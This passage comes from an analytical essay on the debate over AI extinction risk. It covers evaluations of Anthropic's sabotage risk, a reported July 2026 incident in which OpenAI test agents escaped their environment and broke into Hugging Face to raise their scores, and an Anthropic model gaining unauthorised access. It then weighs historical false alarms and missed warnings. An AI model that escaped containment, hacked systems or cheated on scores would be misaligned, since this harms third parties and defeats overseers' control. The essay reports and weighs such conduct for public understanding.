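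The last row gives the sceptics' answer to frightening experiments. A researcher who pushes hard enough can probably get even a harmless model to misbehave. A fail is then weak evidence too, because it is strong evidence only when safe models rarely fail.

A pass also applies only to the model tested, as Anthropic's published judgements of its own models illustrate. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, while noting that the evidence could still support the lower rating.

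METR reviewed that judgement in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In the table's terms, too few dangerous models might fail.

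METR's reason for judging the models safe, their limited capability, matters as much as the verdict. If alignment training had made them safe, there would be some hope that the same training would work on their successors. But limited capability is only a temporary protection, because AI companies are working to make their models more capable.

Outsiders also depend on the companies for information. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in unredacted form. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, but only over four weeks ending in mid-March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke out.

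### The July 2026 warning shot

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face to get material that would raise their scores. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, dates the activity inside Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

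The incident did limited immediate harm, but many people called it a warning shot. OpenAI itself used the phrase in August. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Representative Greg Casar called for compulsory safety testing and disclosure of such incidents.

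Others thought the alarm was overdone. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who said the agent had not gone rogue because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* (Henrys) quotes Matt Suiche, an engineer who said his company's agents already got similar results with older models. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants, blamed poor isolation. Nuclear operators often cut critical systems off from the internet, but OpenAI had left a connection.

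Woodward is right that the agents didn't rebel, but the argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on rebellion. The racing program that went round in circles wasn't rebelling either. OpenAI's agents pursued a high score in much the same way, but they were far more capable and harmed another company in the process. The incident doesn't show that an AI system would seek lasting power or resist people who tried to stop it. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, in conditions unlike those of OpenAI's public products.

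Suiche's and Khlaaf's comments make the incident less surprising but no less worrying. If agents like these are common and companies isolate them badly, more incidents will follow. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the incident looked like a big warning shot to people outside the company, but that related incidents had been happening inside it for a while.

The public might never have heard about the July incident. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report critical incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the incident, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. OpenAI chose to disclose the incident and brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess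 the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Under these laws, companies can keep most warning shots quiet, so the public may not learn of them.

### How one company head changed his mind

Dario Amodei changed his position as the evidence changed. In 2023, he thought that slowing down made little sense and that it was too early for strict rules. He still opposed slowing down in January 2026, when he called the idea of stopping AI or substantially slowing it untenable in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple, needing little more than data and computing power, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies held back. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop or to enforce an agreement.

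By June, Amodei was writing that the most capable models, such as Anthropic's own Mythos, already posed cyber risks. He believed that biological risks might follow soon and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come not long after. In April, Anthropic had disclosed a small escape by Mythos, which had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when a researcher received an email from the model. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and proposed three steps towards it.

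The obstacles Amodei described in January remained, as the recipe for building powerful AI was still simple and China was still competing. But the dangers had become more concrete, which can justify attempting something difficult that hadn't seemed worth the trouble before. His change of mind fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's, since it came gradually and without any event that everyone recognised as decisive. But he runs one of the leading AI companies and sees its results months before the public does, and by his own account governments were already late when he called for a slowdown.

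### Whether an attempt at extinction would be visible

Someone can accept that AI systems may escape control and still doubt that they could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for RAND, an American policy research institute. They considered three methods: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate overheating of the planet. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

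The RAND researchers didn't think nuclear war would be enough to cause extinction, even with dust and soot blocking out sunlight. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and the AI system would then have to find the survivors or prevent them from recovering. Overheating the planet would take industrial quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by either disease or overheating, but they didn't think it could happen by accident. The system would have to have the goal of causing extinction, control important physical infrastructure, get people to help without realising what they were doing, and keep itself running after everyone who maintained it was dead.

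Most of this would take a long time and leave traces, so people would probably notice and have a chance to respond. If so, that is a good argument for waiting, or at least for spending more on watching for those four abilities and less on stopping AI now.

The July incident gives some idea of how visible an attempt might be. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days but didn't know whose it was, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until eight days after the first intrusion. Those agents weren't trying to cause a catastrophe. One of the RAND study's requirements is that the AI system can deceive people and avoid detection, so any system able to carry out the plan would also be unusually good at hiding it. Even if people noticed an attempt, that would help only if they could still stop it.

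The RAND study also covers only extinction. An AI system could cause an existential catastrophe by taking permanent control without killing everyone, which would be much easier. It wouldn't need to release a disease or build factories to produce greenhouse gases, and people might voluntarily hand over much of the control because the system was useful. The study gives good reasons to think extinction is less likely than existential catastrophe, but it is much less reassuring about existential catastrophe itself.

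### What would change people's minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out which evidence would bring the two sides together. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. They discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk by 2100.

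The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics more and a no would reassure the concerned, but they calculated that the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point on average.

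The researchers found little sign that either side had misunderstood the other or ignored its arguments. The two sides also made similar forecasts for the next few years, so most of what happens before 2030 won't show which of them is right. They disagreed about the longer term and about where the burden of proof lies. The sceptics thought extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed very strong evidence. The concerned thought building something more intelligent than people was so dangerous that the other side should have to show it was safe.

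The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Many of the sceptics therefore doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe this century but were much less doubtful that it could eventually do enormous harm.

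The study had only 22 participants, so it can't show what most sceptics would accept. The discussions took place in 2023, before AI agents had broken into anything, and some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since. But the question they chose has proved hard to answer, because the experiments on self-copying that Uuk and colleagues reviewed gave contradictory results.

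## What false alarms and late responses have cost before

Since evidence about AI may not settle the dispute in time, both sides cite how earlier warnings turned out. People who want early action point to asbestos, which governments took a century to ban, while those who fear overreaction point to the 1976 American swine flu vaccination campaign, which was meant for an epidemic that never came. Neither example shows how often warnings prove right, or how similar AI is to asbestos or swine flu.

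### Asbestos and the ozone layer

The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), with 14 case studies on hazards such as X-rays, benzene and overfishing. A second volume (2013) added lead in petrol, mercury poisoning and other cases. In most of these cases, somebody noticed the harm early, but companies and governments did little for decades.

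*Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, dates the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the sharp, glass-like dust was injuring workers. Nobody refuted her report or acted on it. In 1930 a government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust controls the next year but prosecuted only two offenders before 1969. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain and the European Union did not ban all forms of asbestos until the end of the 1990s.

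By then, researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU to die of asbestos diseases over the next 35 years. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate, made for Greenpeace, that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 of 52,600 expected cases in the Netherlands and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

One reason for the delay was that the diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. Factories had usually become less dusty by then, so whenever doctors proved harm, companies could reply that the evidence applied only to earlier conditions. It would take another 20 years to find out whether the newer conditions were also harmful.

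The asbestos case strongly supports acting promptly on good evidence, but gives weaker support for acting before there is any. By 1965, 67 years after Deane's report, the link with cancer was no longer in serious doubt, and a Dutch ban that year would still have prevented almost two-thirds of the cases. The victims mostly lacked a government willing to enforce its own rules against a profitable industry.

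The ozone layer is a better precedent for acting on a theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed this loss. Three years later the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, under a law that required only "a reasonable expectation" of harm, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. Joe Farman, who later helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, writes in the European Environment Agency's first volume that nobody took any other action before the evidence was compelling. Europe did freeze its CFC production capacity in 1980, but most of its factories were already running well below capacity.

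Du Pont, the largest producer, had promised in a full-page advertisement in 1975 to stop making the gases if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. But Du Pont had not specified what evidence would trigger this conditional commitment and would judge for itself whether there was any. It denied until 1986 that such evidence existed.

The ozone hole surprised everyone, including Farman. Models had predicted small, slow losses that would start high above the tropics, and NASA's software had flagged the very low Antarctic readings as suspect. Farman and two colleagues published their discovery in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, 28 months later. They could act that quickly partly because they had been negotiating since 1981 and had agreed on a framework treaty two months before the discovery was published. The early talks had achieved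 little by themselves, but they shortened the time governments needed to respond once the evidence came.

Countries have since phased out more than 99% of the controlled substances, and the WMO, the UN's weather agency, expects the ozone layer to recover to its 1980s level by mid-century. The WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But CFCs were an easier problem than AI. Thirteen groups of companies made three-quarters of them and were content to switch to substitutes they could sell. The damage also came slowly enough for people to discover the hole, argue about it and still repair most of it.

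### How many false alarms were false

The European Environment Agency also looked for false alarms, cases in which governments had taken precautions against a danger that didn't exist. It invited industry representatives to submit examples and got no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They concluded that four were, meaning that a government had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the danger wasn't real.

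| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
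| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced, but their count is too uncertain to support that. If all 32 unclear cases proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the review, Cox (2007) objected that its criteria could turn a doubtful danger into a "real" one. For example, to be safe, regulators often assume the worst about a chemical, and the reviewers had treated such assumptions as facts. Their list of real dangers also includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration considers safe.

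The 11 cases without government action matter more for AI than for chemicals. No health agency withdrew the MMR vaccine over fears that it caused autism, so the scare doesn't count as a regulatory false alarm, but vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents were frightened. People who object to talk of extinction are often worried that the warning itself will cause this kind of harm, even if no law follows, and a review limited to regulation can't measure that.

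We also can't use the figures to work out how often warnings are right. Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a few books by critics of regulation, which concentrate on famous scares. Useful products that caution kept off the market may be missing from every list. *Late lessons* mostly covers hazards known to be real by the time it was written, so missed warnings were bound to dominate. To find the true rate, someone would have to collect warnings before anyone knew the outcomes and follow them all.

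The review does support the narrower conclusion that a claim that some past danger was only a scare needs checking as much as the original warning did. Critics confidently dismissed acid rain, ozone layer damage and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and all three were real. Hansen and Tickner also cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists in advance to cast doubt on any hazard linked to their products.

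### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts believed a new strain always led to a major epidemic. The last two pandemics had killed about 70,000 Americans in 1957 and 33,000 in 1968. President Gerald Ford said he would rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it" and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

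No epidemic came. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the Center for Disease Control (CDC) had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease that attacks the nerves, including six deaths. The CDC suspended the programme. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all. The programme cost about $124 million, and the 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost the government another $100 million.

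A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion in deaths, illness and lost work. If vaccination would have halved the harm from a similar pandemic, it was worth $224 million as long as the chance of one was above about 11%. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, which the CDC's director at the time, David Sencer, co-wrote, argues that the benefits would have far outweighed the small risk from the vaccine if the virus had spread. Sencer was defending his own decision, but the arithmetic supports it.

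One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer thought it would then take too long to distribute, as it had in 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. But the committee never properly discussed the idea, and several scientists who met Ford felt that he had already made up his mind. Evidence that the virus was mild also had little effect. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none.

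Making the vaccine early meant that officials could use it if it was needed. Most of the harm came from injecting 40 million people before anyone knew whether that was necessary. Some extra haste was defensible because of the lead time, but the officials could have reconsidered at each stage.

### Nuclear power

Critics of precaution also argue that fear of nuclear power has led to more deaths than nuclear power itself. John Graham, an American risk analyst, blamed caution after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for stopping new reactors and leaving the United States dependent on fossil fuels. Air pollution from those fuels kills people every year, even without accidents.

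Hansen and Tickner reject nuclear power as an example of a false alarm. They point out that American utilities had begun to abandon reactors well before the accident. By late 1975 the utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Fear therefore explains only part of the decline. But the argument also depends on how many people died from burning coal instead, and Hansen and Tickner don't estimate this when they list the accidents, waste and expense of nuclear power.

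Economists have estimated how many deaths resulted from closing existing reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha calculated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied Japan, where electricity became more expensive after the reactors shut down and people heated their homes less. They estimated that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

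These estimates come from statistical models and may be far off, but they are a serious argument against careless precaution. Its victims are hard to identify because death certificates don't record reactor closures. The same would be true of people who died of a disease that a delayed AI system might have cured. But engineers had decades of experience with reactors when Germany closed them, so they understood the danger much better than anyone understands the danger of superintelligence.

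### Whether people stop listening

False alarms might also do harm later, if people who have heard several ignore a true one. The best evidence on this cry-wolf effect comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But Simmons and Sutter didn't think forecasters could save lives simply by warning less often, because the lives saved by greater trust would roughly equal those lost in tornadoes that struck with less warning or none.

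Surveys have given mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although most had little idea how common false alarms were in their county. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that neither the share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would take shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to do so.

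Simmons and Sutter's result deserves more weight than any one survey because they counted deaths and injuries, while surveys rely on what people say they do. But areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the economists couldn't measure. There is probably a cry-wolf effect, but it is modest, and Americans still respond to tornado warnings even though most are false.

How forecasters word a warning may matter more than a few false alarms. In an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of frost, but making it slightly more accurate had no significant effect on whether they followed it. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings,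 similarly recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning and explaining afterwards why an alarm was false.

Warnings about AI are harder to check than tornado warnings. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and everyone soon knows whether it was right. If someone gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, a safe decade won't clearly prove them wrong, since they considered that the likelier outcome. People may still remember the warning as a false alarm. Vaguer warnings are even harder to check, so people may judge them by whether the latest model has done anything terrible.

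### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists have sometimes asked for a pause in their own field. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The bacteria belonged to a species that lives in the human gut, and some feared that altered ones would escape and spread cancer or untreatable infections. In July 1974, before any such accident had happened, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

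Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. Scientists would still not do the most dangerous experiments. The pause had lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health issued official rules in June 1976.

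Nearly everyone at the meeting was a scientist, apart from some officials, lawyers and journalists. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel then let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

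The feared epidemics never came. Regulators began relaxing the rules within a few years, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it. The alarm was probably false, judging by the outcome, although nobody can rule out that the precautions prevented some harm. The alarm also did little harm itself, since it delayed some experiments for months but didn't stop the technology from developing.

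Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, at least when few laboratories can do the work and there is little money in it yet. It doesn't show that AI companies could do the same. Corporate scientists have dominated frontier AI for years, and Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should agree on rules with the public before corporate scientists dominate a field, because after that it would be too late.

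### GPT-2 and the six-month pause

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained and published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

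Many researchers accused OpenAI of hype when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it thought the model too dangerous to release, and sceptics still cite this as a false alarm. The danger was real, but OpenAI warned of it too early. In 2024 the company reported that covert propaganda campaigns were using its much better models, though with little success. The delay did no obvious harm and gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions. But a company acting alone can delay a technology only until somebody copies it, which in this case took six months.

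Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

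No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't yet training GPT-5, but it continued with other work. Musk launched a rival AI company in July. The signatories had wanted the six months to develop shared safety rules, and hadn't predicted a catastrophe in that time. When none occurred, some people still took this as proof that the letter had been a false alarm. Nobody can say what a pause would have achieved, because there wasn't one.

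The letter is better evidence about how companies respond to requests. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind, and nobody could check whether the others had stopped. Later proposals to slow AI have had to deal with both problems. The letter also drew a lot of attention to the risk, but it came so soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 that its influence on politicians is hard to separate from theirs.

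### Why extinction fits the record badly

After asbestos and swine flu, people were still alive to count the deaths, file lawsuits and change the rules. Human extinction would leave nobody to do this, so no historical record could contain a missed warning of it. People have often predicted the end of humanity, and they have been wrong every time. Those failures are weaker evidence against new predictions than they seem, because anyone alive to check such a prediction will find that it failed.

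If dangers capable of killing everyone had been common, history should contain more disasters that killed a large part of humanity, and more narrow escapes. Their scarcity is some evidence that humanity has not been living with great danger all along, but it has little bearing on a technology that nobody has built before.

Governments that regulate chemicals make both kinds of mistake and can learn from both. They can relax the rules if they have banned too many harmless products, and tighten them if people fall ill. With extinction, they can learn only from false alarms, because nobody would be left to learn from a missed warning. Each false alarm will make the next warning look less credible, so a government that relies only on its experience will demand more and more evidence, however large the danger is.

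## What public warnings about AI do besides warn

False alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings. Critics think talk of AI extinction risk also does more immediate harm, even if the danger is real. In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, Nature ran an editorial against such talk. Its editors wrote that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also wrote that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves other communities out.

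Nature covered the risks of these warnings again in April 2026, in a feature by Elizabeth Gibney. By September, critics were also accusing AI companies of using fear to get rules that would hold back their competitors.

In a 2023 reply to the editorial, Price and Connelly argued that *Nature* had no good grounds for dismissing the danger. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, objected that the editors had attacked scientists' motives by comparing their warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". He is right that attacking motives is a poor way to find out whether a danger is real. But his objection doesn't refute the charges, because whether a warning does harm, for example by starting a race, doesn't depend only on whether it is true.

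### Who gets to speak

Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that numbers help draw those boundaries, because a probability of doom sounds precise and impartial and so gives whoever offers it the authority of an expert, even when nobody could have calculated it.

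Executives and computer scientists got most of the attention in 2023, but their critics gained some too. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, who all objected to the emphasis on extinction, gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around the time the warnings peaked. This shows that they had an audience, but not that ministers invited them to meetings.

In September 2026 the warnings again came mostly from inside the industry. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who compared AI executives to a priesthood speaking Latin to keep everyone else uninformed. Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties for developers whose systems break the law. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could switch off its models, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI's latest model withdrawn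 if the company couldn't guarantee its safety. The insiders had chosen the subject, but within a day politicians were asking for much more than Amodei had proposed. This is hard to reconcile with Nature's claim that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation.

### Distraction from present harms

The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Richards and his co-authors, who compared the case for AI risk to Pascal's wager, argued that this happens because institutions have limited attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the complaint after Coxon's resignation and named data centres and military AI as the neglected subjects. Warnings may also have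 the opposite effect, since someone worried about one danger of a technology may start to notice others.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested which of these happens to individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

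Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study included every rating. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, values under 0.05 are significant.

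| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
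| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also rose, though only one of those increases was significant. The seventh, in the second study, fell by 0.42 and only just missed significance. A fall is what we would expect if extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. The third study didn't find one. Its unadjusted figures give a range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect, so it would probably have detected a fall as large as 0.42. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms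 than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of coverage. Participants could also call every danger serious, whereas a parliament with limited days or a foundation with a limited budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result leaves open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention.

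Institutions' actions in 2023 give some evidence about whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of talk about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. At the Bletchley summit, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already working on present harms.

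Foundations didn't abandon those harms either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which does similar work, rose by about two-thirds. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" went up after the spring's warnings, as did searches for four of five well-known organisations in the field. None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings, because ChatGPT had made every AI subject more popular and foundations may have settled some of the grants months earlier.

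The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, while its duties for general-purpose models, which cover catastrophic risks, took effect on time. The Commission said the technical standards for the high-risk rules weren't ready, and companies had lobbied for more time. Neither has much to do with fear of extinction, though someone who believes that extinction warnings distract from present harms could cite the difference in timing.

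*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the House of Lords, which called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and didn't want them to divert policymakers from cyber attacks, terrorism and disinformation. Narayanan, who had also argued that such concerns were a distraction, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He no longer saw this effect in public opinion or among AI policy lobby groups. He thought that since the executive order, campaigners on present harms and those on catastrophic ones had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

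### Whether warnings sped up AI

A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI could be very powerful. Investors and engineers who hear it may decide to build the technology, either for profit or because they would rather build it themselves than leave it to someone less careful.

The founding of OpenAI is the best evidence that warnings about AI can lead people to build it. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk, who had compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Altman had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from building it, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Altman later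 credited Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, with getting many people interested in building AGI, helping Google DeepMind's founders raise money and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Similarly, researchers who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left to found Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of the main donors to research on existential risk, led its first large funding round. So at least two of the leading AI companies exist partly because people feared AI.

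*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the recent boom: ChatGPT attracted investment, and the faster development then made people worry. This is convincing for the public warnings of 2023, which came after the boom began. But OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, might not have existed without the earlier warnings.

Nobody knows how much later AI would have arrived in that case. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google would probably have built something like ChatGPT eventually, but it had been slow to release its chatbots and sped up only after it saw how popular OpenAI's was. The early warnings may well have brought powerful AI forward by some years.

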